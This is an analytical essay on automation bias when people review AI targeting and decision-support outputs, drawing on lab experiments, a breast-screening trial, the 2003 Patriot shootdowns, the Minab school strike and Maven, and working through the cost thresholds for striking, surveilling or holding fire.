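In the Australian experiment, which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 military cadets controlled a simulated gun while watching videos of about 20 seconds. The videos showed a person of unknown loyalty carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone. Some videos had labels like those that AI software puts on objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets' decisions were about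 as good whether the labels were right, wrong or absent.

With only 81 cadets, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people prefer their own senses when they can see the evidence. The cadets could look at the phone, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and could get new information only from the robot.

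Many real reviewers are closer to the second position. A soldier at a checkpoint can look at the car, but an analyst reviewing a name that software picked out from phone records may see little besides those records. If so, the results from videos and aircraft pictures, where people could check the advice, probably overstate how well that analyst would do.

### What a time limit changes

Two recent experiments suggest that hurry doesn't always make people follow wrong advice more often, although it still made their results worse.

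*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which 485 people were given reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with an explanation. About half of the participants had a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, which is not a reliable difference.

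Accuracy still fell on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Among people who used it at least twice, those without a time limit solved 20% of these puzzles, and those with 30 seconds solved 12%. Some people rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. This is less of a danger in a yes-or-no decision, because a reviewer who rejects a false flag has already reached the right answer.

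The 72% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some people would have given them without its help. In the researchers' first experiment, which had no time limit, people without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, and people with access to one got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. The bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, even though people who asked for it followed it about four times in five.

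Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by about 12 points, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. A reviewer who feels sure after seeing the classifier's output may therefore be no more likely to be right. Still, Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that deferring to an AI on a well-defined task can be rational if the AI is more accurate.

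The other experiment is medical. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

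Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An estimate can move part of the way towards advice, and researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. In the paper's own model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first one, and for more when time was short. So when the AI was badly wrong, hurried experts ended up further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

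Besides deciding between "target" and "civilian", an officer may have to estimate how many civilians are in a building. Unlike that decision, the estimate can be wrong by degrees, so a hurried officer could move too far towards a bad estimate from software without ever seeming to defer to it.

Twenty-eight experts is a small group, and AI may not have caused all of the 7%. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, so a few pathologists might have changed a right answer to a wrong one after two weeks even without AI. A second unaided reading would have shown how many.

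### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Advice accepted | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | about 8% | easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Comparable civilians | about 18% | easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 participants | 58% | rounds in which a random robot disagreed |
| Shaw and Nave, 30-second limit | Puzzle solvers who consulted a chatbot | 72% | consultations in which it was wrong |

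The figures vary partly because the researchers counted different things. The aircraft figures include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no right answer to give up. The puzzle figure covers only people who chose to ask for advice, many of whom presumably didn't know the answer.

The stakes people imagined also differ. The Israeli personnel were most averse to the machine when a strike would harm many bystanders. But Holbrook's participants were reminded that children might die, and they still changed their minds more often than not in response to a robot's random advice. They were less willing to change a judgment from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the reminders may have had some effect. Real stakes could make people rely on a machine less or more. A soldier who may kill a family has a strong reason to check the machine's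 answer, but Dobos and colleagues describe a worry that people might follow a machine partly to share the blame with it.

Training can reduce automation bias or increase it. West Point teaches cadets to match their trust to a system's reliability, and the cadets did better than the civilians. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had also been trained, but in an organisation that relied on the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment on individuals would miss errors that come from the organisation, such as those that would result if an army's procedures told people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted.

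None of these experiments took place in combat, so the participants weren't afraid of being shot and had no commander waiting for more targets. They also knew that researchers were recording their decisions, which may have made them more careful than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

The experiments are short as well. The cadets judged ten aircraft in the main task, the Australians watched 12 videos, and the pathologists looked at 20 images. In the invented example, the classifier flags 585 people in the original 10,000 cases and more than 5,000 when the unit examines the whole district. A reviewer who is careful with the tenth flag may not be careful with the five-hundredth, and a 12-minute experiment (the median time for the West Point survey) can't show whether that happens.

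The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission. Participants had to make their own judgment in every round, so they could not stop looking because the machine had flagged nothing. A test in which the unit's reviewers saw only flagged cases would also leave out these errors.

### Breast screening, where the pairing worked

The best evidence that people and a classifier can do well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI, which is the usual practice. In the AI group, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these images, and two read those with the highest scores.

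The radiologists who had the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. False positives rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women, and the number of readings fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is better, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main test was how many women had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, since such cancers include those that screening missed. The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with the software was no worse by this measure. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the software group and 73.8% in the other group, and cleared the same share of healthy women in both.

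MASAI didn't measure how often radiologists followed a wrong mark, though they may well have done so sometimes. Because the trial compared one whole way of working with another, its results already include any harm from automation bias, and that harm wasn't large enough to cancel the benefit.

The way the clinics used the software probably helped. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with low scores, and so could find a cancer the software had rated unlikely, whereas the invented unit's reviewers see only the flagged cases. The clinics also used the software to reduce the work, not to screen ten times as many women, and radiologists could learn from biopsies whether their suspicions had been right. An army would have better reason to expect a similar result if it reviewed every case, gave its analysts fewer cases and found out afterwards who had been a fighter.

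Commanders could copy the trial's method more easily. They could draw lots to decide which shifts use the classifier, then compare the errors of people working alone with those of people working with it. They would still need independent evidence about each case.

Even a successful pairing can get worse over time. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Radiologists in a trial may also check a new tool more carefully than they will after five years of finding it right.

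### A better classifier and less checking

Checking takes effort and helps only when the classifier is wrong. If half of the flags are mistakes, a careful reviewer will soon find one, but if only one in a thousand is, the reviewer could check all day and find nothing. The reviewer is then much like a radiologist looking for rare cancers, except that the rare thing is the machine's error. It is reasonable to check a more reliable machine somewhat less, but people may reduce their checking by more than the improvement justifies.

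Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. This fits the explanation, but it isn't quite a comparison of accurate and inaccurate automation, because the variation itself may keep people alert. An aid that was unreliable an hour ago might be unreliable again.

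The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua made a more direct comparison in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications, some with a high-quality AI and others with a lower-quality one. The recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more readily, and were less accurate than those with the worse one.

This result comes from one experiment with recruiters, who don't make decisions about killing, and it may not hold elsewhere. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what is being decided, and the West Point cadets also trusted an adviser more when they believed it was well tested. Anyone who adds human review to a classifier should at least measure whether reviewers check less carefully when the classifier improves.

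The invented unit can illustrate the harm this might do. Suppose its reviewers reject 20% of the 90 correct flags and 60% of the 495 false ones, which leaves 198 civilians on the list. The unit then buys a better classifier, which flags the same 90 targets but only 297 civilians, a false positive rate of 3% instead of 5%. The reviewers hear that it is better and check less, so they now reject only 10% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones.

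| | Original classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians flagged | 495 | 297 |
| Share of these that reviewers reject | 60% | 20% |
| Civilians left after review | 198 | about 238 |
| Targets flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of these that reviewers reject | 20% | 10% |
| Targets left after review | 72 | 81 |

The classifier makes 40% fewer false alarms, but about 40 more civilians remain on the list after review. If the reviewers had kept rejecting 60%, only about 119 would have remained.

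In general, if the classifier flags F civilians and the reviewers reject a share r of them, F × (1 − r) are left. Write F₁ and r₁ for the old classifier and F₂ and r₂ for the new one. More civilians stay on the list after the upgrade if:

(1 − r₂) ÷ (1 − r₁) > F₁ ÷ F₂

Here the share of false flags that reviewers let through doubles, from 40% to 80%, while the number of false flags falls by a factor of only 1.67. The reviewers could have relaxed a little without increasing the overall harm, because rejecting at least a third of the 297 false flags would have let through no more than 198 civilians.

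Even the lax review is better for civilians than no review, which would leave all 297. It also catches nine more targets than the strict review did, so a commander who cares mainly about misses might welcome the change. The strict reviewers dismissed so many correct flags that they and the original classifier together caught only 72 targets, eight fewer than the hurried people had caught alone.

The fall from 60% to 20% is invented, and nobody has measured one that steep among people reviewing military targets. With the better classifier, 297 of 387 flags (about 77%) are still wrong, so reviewers who learned how their cases turned out would have no reason to relax. Reviewers might relax if they were told only that the false positive rate had dropped to 3%.

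Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback can help people catch a chatbot's errors. When participants got immediate feedback and a small payment for each right answer, they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't become more suspicious in general. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which helped more.

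The unit can't give its reviewers that kind of feedback on most real flags, because it may never learn who was a fighter, but it can measure their performance again after the upgrade. Their 60% catch rate was measured with the old classifier. Combining it with the new classifier's 297 false flags in a safety case would give an estimate of 119 wrongly approved civilians, half the real number.

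## Checking whether human review works under pressure

An army that relies on reviewers to catch a classifier's false flags needs to know whether they still catch them in a real operation, when flags arrive fast and commanders want targets. A reviewer needs enough time, some information that didn't come from the classifier, the skill to interpret it, and the freedom to refuse approval. Reviewers who lack any of these may approve nearly everything, and the records of their reviews will look much like those of reviewers who catch errors.

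### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest of these to check, because it only takes arithmetic. In the invented example, the classifier flags 585 people. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 97.5 hours, or about 12 eight-hour shifts. When the unit runs the classifier on the whole district, it flags 5,170 people, and reviewing them at the same pace takes about 108 shifts. If six reviewers had one shift to finish that list, they would have about 33 seconds for each person.

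More time does little to help a reviewer who has only the same evidence as the classifier. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photograph. The match came with a written warning that it wasn't sufficient grounds for an arrest, and the police made a second check by showing a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams out. But the contractor had seen the thief only in the same footage. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in that footage, so anyone who compared the pictures was likely to see a resemblance too. Evidence of where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been an independent check. In 2024 Detroit agreed that its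 police would no longer arrest people because of a match alone, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.

Reviewers' skill is hard to maintain. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the view of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. Designers often automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better, then leave a person to notice its mistakes. That person may be worse at the task than the machine and now seldom practises it.

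Freedom to refuse depends on the design of the software as well as on orders. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, points out that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will mostly approve. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants software to hide its confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and wants whoever authorises a strike to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria. Both measures take time, and Talbert admits that people under pressure may carry them out without thinking. A supervisor could check for this by reading the sentences, since four hundred identical ones would show that people were not giving reasons.

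### Signs that review has failed

Approval of nearly every case, decisions made in a few seconds and no recorded refusals all suggest that review has stopped working, though each can have an innocent explanation.

An approval rate means little until someone compares it with the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose reviewers approve a share A of all flags, and a share w of the flags are wrong. Even if the reviewers never reject a correct flag:

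wrong approvals as a share of all flags ≥ A − (1 − w)

In the invented example, w, the share of flags that are wrong, is about 85%. Reviewers who approved 98% of the 585 flags would approve wrong flags on at least 483 civilians. If only one flag in a hundred were wrong, the same approval rate could result from careful work.

Time spent per case is an unreliable measure of how carefully someone reviewed it, because some mistakes are obvious at a glance and a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Logging which evidence reviewers opened, and whether they took longer on doubtful cases than on clear ones, is more informative. Reviewers who spend the same 20 seconds on every person, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender's targets, are probably not weighing the evidence.

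A log with no refusals may mean that nobody refused or that nobody recorded the refusals. Refusals can also have no effect. Suppose each reviewer approves 40% of false flags, and a commander sends each refused flag to a second reviewer and, if that reviewer also refuses, to a third. If the reviewers judge independently, 78% of false flags will eventually be approved (1 − 0.6³). An auditor would therefore need to follow each flag through the whole process, because each reviewer's own record could look acceptable.

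The most direct test is to plant known false flags among the classifier's own, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove the planted flags before anyone can act on them. If reviewers reject 30 out of 50, their true rejection rate for such flags probably lies between about 45% and 74%. That estimate is imprecise, but it can distinguish reviewers who catch most false flags from reviewers who catch almost none. The planted flags have to resemble the classifier's real mistakes, because reviewers would catch obvious errors more often than real ones.

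Armed forces don't seem to publish tests like this. Most public knowledge of review in war comes from inquiries into disasters, which can show how a review failed but not how often reviews fail.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army took the Patriot air defence system to Iraq in 2003 to shoot down ballistic missiles. The system's computer classifies whatever the radar detects and shows the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Patriot also sends coded signals to aircraft, and friendly ones should identify themselves in reply.

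On 22 March, two days into the invasion, a Patriot computer classified an approaching British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile. The Tornado wasn't sending the signal that would have identified it as friendly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both people on board.

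In the other fatal case, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot died after a Patriot computer misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined why such mistakes were possible. It found that the friend-or-foe signals had performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. It also found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach would suit heavy missile attacks, but over 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

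The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about one in 20,000. But if their only targets were those two aircraft and the nine missiles, 18% of the targets were friendly. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a minute chance of failure could lead to a shootdown. An automatic procedure makes sense when there are many incoming missiles and hesitation could get people killed. In Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, but the crews still had training and settings meant for heavy missile attacks.

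That training had also weakened some of the skills they now needed. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied".

The operator in the F/A-18 case is the clearer example of automation bias, because he had information that he didn't examine. This seems closer to the weak form, in which someone never looks at the contrary evidence, than to the strong form that Jovchevski and colleagues see in the Patriot cases. The crew in the Tornado case are harder to classify. They had a minute, no identifying signal from the plane and hardly any outside information, so they probably didn't have a reasonable chance to discover the mistake.

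The Army has since changed the rules. According to Brookings, its manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the system detects and tracks the target but a person decides whether to fire. Crews can still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. This is reasonable, since a missile may leave no time for a person to decide. But in 2003 the computer had classified both planes as missiles. If it made that mistake again, the crew would presumably follow the rules for missiles, so the change mainly protects planes that the computer recognises as planes. The Defense Science Board also wanted the military to repair the friend-or-foe signals and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, which could protect a misclassified plane.

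### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

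The mistake began years before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a Guard naval facility. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark about them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it.

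The administration then demanded an overwhelming first assault, which the inquiry officials said left less time to finalise the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. For this attack, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, cut much of that work to several minutes.

Reviewers may have spent more than a few minutes on the school. The compound was a fixed site on a list that the military had probably kept for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would normally have reviewed such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Still, staff who spend hours building a list have more chances to notice an odd entry than staff who receive the list almost finished.

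Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked what the building was. The Pentagon built up teams of these specialists after the Kabul strike of 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%. US Central Command, which conducted the attack, went from ten people on its team to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of those posts to help with the Iran campaign. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

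No member of the civilian-harm team looked at the school before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. An AI assistant could help one person review more targets, but not those that commanders never sent for review.

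American doctrine offers another optional check, called target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that nobody has established whether it carried out the vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying profession over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs. If so, the reviewers may have lacked skill as well as time.

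### Maven's part in the strike

According to the inquiry officials, some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

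Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that the missile almost certainly flew to the coordinates it was given and that AI was not the main problem. He had no inside knowledge of the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions on what to attack. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

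These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, the military fed it into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed the school as a recommended target for the first day. Some Maven users then assumed that a problem would have triggered a warning. Palantir has an obvious interest in emphasizing the faulty data. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, when the full inquiry had barely begun. Even if they are right about who made the wrong entry, others may have relied too much on Maven later.

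The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that is harder to reconcile with the earlier account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Perhaps that platform wasn't Maven, or perhaps the people who saw the warnings weren't the ones who expected Maven to provide them. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, both accounts could be true.

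| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a naval facility | Bad data |
| The 2019 remark never reached the database | Bad data, because of unconnected systems |
| Some users expected Maven to flag old information | Probably automation bias (an error of omission) |
| Officials reportedly ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence | Haste, and close to the opposite of automation bias |
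| No civilian-harm specialist examined the site | Missing review |

Only the expectation about Maven looks like automation bias, and even that depends on whether its users had a reasonable chance to check. Contrary evidence was easy to find. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Livingstone cites. But someone with hundreds of targets and a deadline may not have had time to search for evidence about any of them.

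A process without AI might have made the same mistake. Several people had already reviewed the building without correcting the entry. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Any process that treated the database as true would have left the school on the target list, however carefully people followed it. A process that required one outside source for each target could have caught the mistake with an internet search. Bad data explains how the school got on the list, but it doesn't fully excuse the review's failure, because the review was supposed to test the list.

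Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if they all consult the same entry. The military's process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but they are likely to make the same mistake if the entry is wrong and they all trust it.

Faster targeting also makes each weakness in the data matter more. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. If one entry in 200 were as wrong as the school's (a rate invented for illustration), the first 1,000 targets would include five such errors and the full 13,000 would include 65. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

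### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

Cooper ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, and officials later said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. By late September the Pentagon had not released the findings, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although United Nations investigators had found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

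The military changed its software before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven can't correct the official database, so a wrong entry may stay there until a person changes it.

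These changes, especially the use of public information, address what went wrong in Minab. Public information gives reviewers something to compare with the database. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but nobody can tell how well the checks work without knowing how many anomalies they missed. Testers could find out by adding outdated entries to a copy of the database and counting how many of those entries Maven flags.

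The upgrade could also encourage the habit that the inquiry officials criticised, because people who expect Maven to flag old information will now be right more often. If they stopped checking for it themselves and Maven caught fewer outdated entries than they had, more would get through.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on intelligence that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found it was false. CNN reported the incident in September, citing four unnamed sources.

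Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That description probably fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it, though how much time the analyst had isn't public. It fits the commanders less well, because they thought they were reading an ordinary analyst's report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers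 have always failed to question where their data came from, but AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

Human review stopped the operation, but only at the last moment. This one success is weak evidence that human review is reliable, because a false report that nobody caught would probably still look like a true one. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Marking every AI-generated finding and attaching its sources would be a simple improvement, since the next reader would then know what to check.

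### Alternatives that never reach the reviewer

Talbert worries more about what software leaves out than about what it gets wrong. He describes automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what he calls the "triage trap", the system shows only one target, so the commander never sees the other targets or explanations and can only approve or refuse the one shown.

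Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise slipped out through a side exit with a lowered head, and the software gave that camera's footage a low priority. When another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the software only because the footage still existed and the other sensor had prompted a search.

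The two problems are harder to separate than Talbert suggests. Skitka's errors of omission include cases in which people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. The distinction probably depends on whether they could have looked elsewhere. Automation bias may explain why nobody opened evidence that was one click away, but retraining the reviewer would achieve nothing if the software had removed that evidence. Filtering isn't new, since human analysts also draw up shortlists, and no commander could examine all 10,000 cases.

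Talbert wants military doctrine to state when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if this slows decisions. Talbert accepts, though, that missile defence may be too fast for some safeguards. The Minab reviewers needed a competing explanation of the same building, such as a note beside the entry that the information was years old and that newer images showed a playground. A list of other targets would have helped them little.

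Reviewers can also check a random sample of the cases that the classifier didn't flag, but the sample may contain no targets. In the invented example, the classifier leaves 9,415 people unflagged, ten of them targets, and a random sample of 500 has about a 42% chance of including at least one. Sampling people who scored just below the threshold would probably find more targets, but it would miss those with very low scores, such as someone who had learned what raises the score.

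## Weighing false alarms against misses

The hypothetical unit's classifier makes half as many errors as its hurried people, and good reviewers can remove some of the remaining errors. Whether the unit should then attack the people still on the list depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake compared with letting a real target go. Every unit that acts on a flag has made a judgment about this, even if nobody has discussed it.

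### When striking costs less than holding back

Suppose a flagged person is a real target with probability p. If the unit strikes, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − p. If it holds back, it makes a miss with probability p. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Striking has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as:

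p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability needed to justify a strike depends only on how bad killing a civilian is relative to missing a target. If killing a civilian is four times as bad, a person must be at least 80% likely to be a target (4 ÷ 5). Of the 585 people the classifier flags, 90 are targets, so each flag has about a 15% chance of being right. Striking all 585 would be justified only if missing a target were at least 5.5 times as bad as killing a civilian (495 ÷ 90).

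In the table, each missed target counts as 1 and each civilian struck counts as 4. The last two rows are based on assumptions that favor the reviewers, namely that they err as often as the hurried people do and that their errors are independent of the classifier's and of one another's.

| The unit strikes | Targets struck | Civilians struck | Share of strikes on real targets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
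| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Everyone the hurried people flag | 80 | 990 | about 7% | 3,980 |
| Everyone the classifier flags | 90 | 495 | about 15% | 1,990 |
| Classifier's flags that one reviewer approves | 72 | about 50 | about 59% | 226 |
| Classifier's flags that two reviewers approve | about 58 | about 5 | about 92% | about 62 |

The classifier halves the harm done by the people's mistakes, but acting on its flags still does about twenty times as much harm as doing nothing. You can't see this by comparing error rates, because that comparison leaves out the option of not striking. Striking does less harm than leaving everyone alone only after two independent reviews.

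The rule applies to each flag separately, and an average can hide flags that fail it. If each flag needed at least a 10% chance of being right, the classifier's whole list would seem to pass because 15% of its flags are right, but only about 5% of the flags added by lowering the threshold from high to middle are right.

A classifier's score is also not the same as p. Suppose that in a test where half of the cases were targets, 90% of the cases with a certain score were real. In a town where 1% of people are targets, only about 8% of the people with that score would be targets. An officer who sees "0.9" on the screen and strikes because it is above 80% has applied the right rule to the score instead of to p.

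### Clinics and courts

Other fields set very different bars, and the formula can be run backwards to find the costs they imply.

| Decision | Bar | What the bar implies |
|---|---|---|
| American radiologists recommend a biopsy after a mammogram | above 2% | Missing a cancer is about 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy |
| English guidelines advise urgent referral for most suspected cancers | 3% | Missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral |
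| A civil court finds against a defendant | above 50% | The two errors are equally bad |
| A criminal court convicts, by Blackstone's ratio | about 91% | Convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one |

Blackstone's ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Judges generally refuse to turn "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, and the people who set the medical thresholds also had to consider how many patients clinics could handle. The implied weights for false alarms and misses are therefore only rough guides to what anyone believed.

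Still, the differences make sense, because some false alarms do more harm than others. A woman who has a needless biopsy has a sore breast and a bad week. A man who is wrongly imprisoned loses years, though a court can at least release him. Nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike, which seems to put the standard of evidence for a strike closer to a criminal court's than to a clinic's.

An army can respond to a flag without striking, for example by watching the person with a drone. If watching a farmer for an hour is a twentieth as bad as missing a target, watching is justified when the chance that the flagged person is a target exceeds about 5%. The classifier's flags easily pass that threshold, so they can be good grounds for surveillance even when they are far too weak to justify a strike.

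### Holding fire when no crew is at risk

A unit that holds back can often wait and look again, although in the formula holding back is final. The only risk in waiting is then that the target escapes or attacks in the meantime. The defence analyst Larry Lewis points out that an unmanned system can wait without putting a crew at risk.

Soldiers at a checkpoint may think that letting a car bomb reach them is as bad as killing the family in an innocent car, which sets their bar for firing at a 50% chance that the car carries a bomb. If a remotely operated vehicle takes their place, and losing it is a twentieth as bad as killing the family, the bar rises to about 95%. The roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot doesn't need to protect itself and so could hold its fire when it is unsure.

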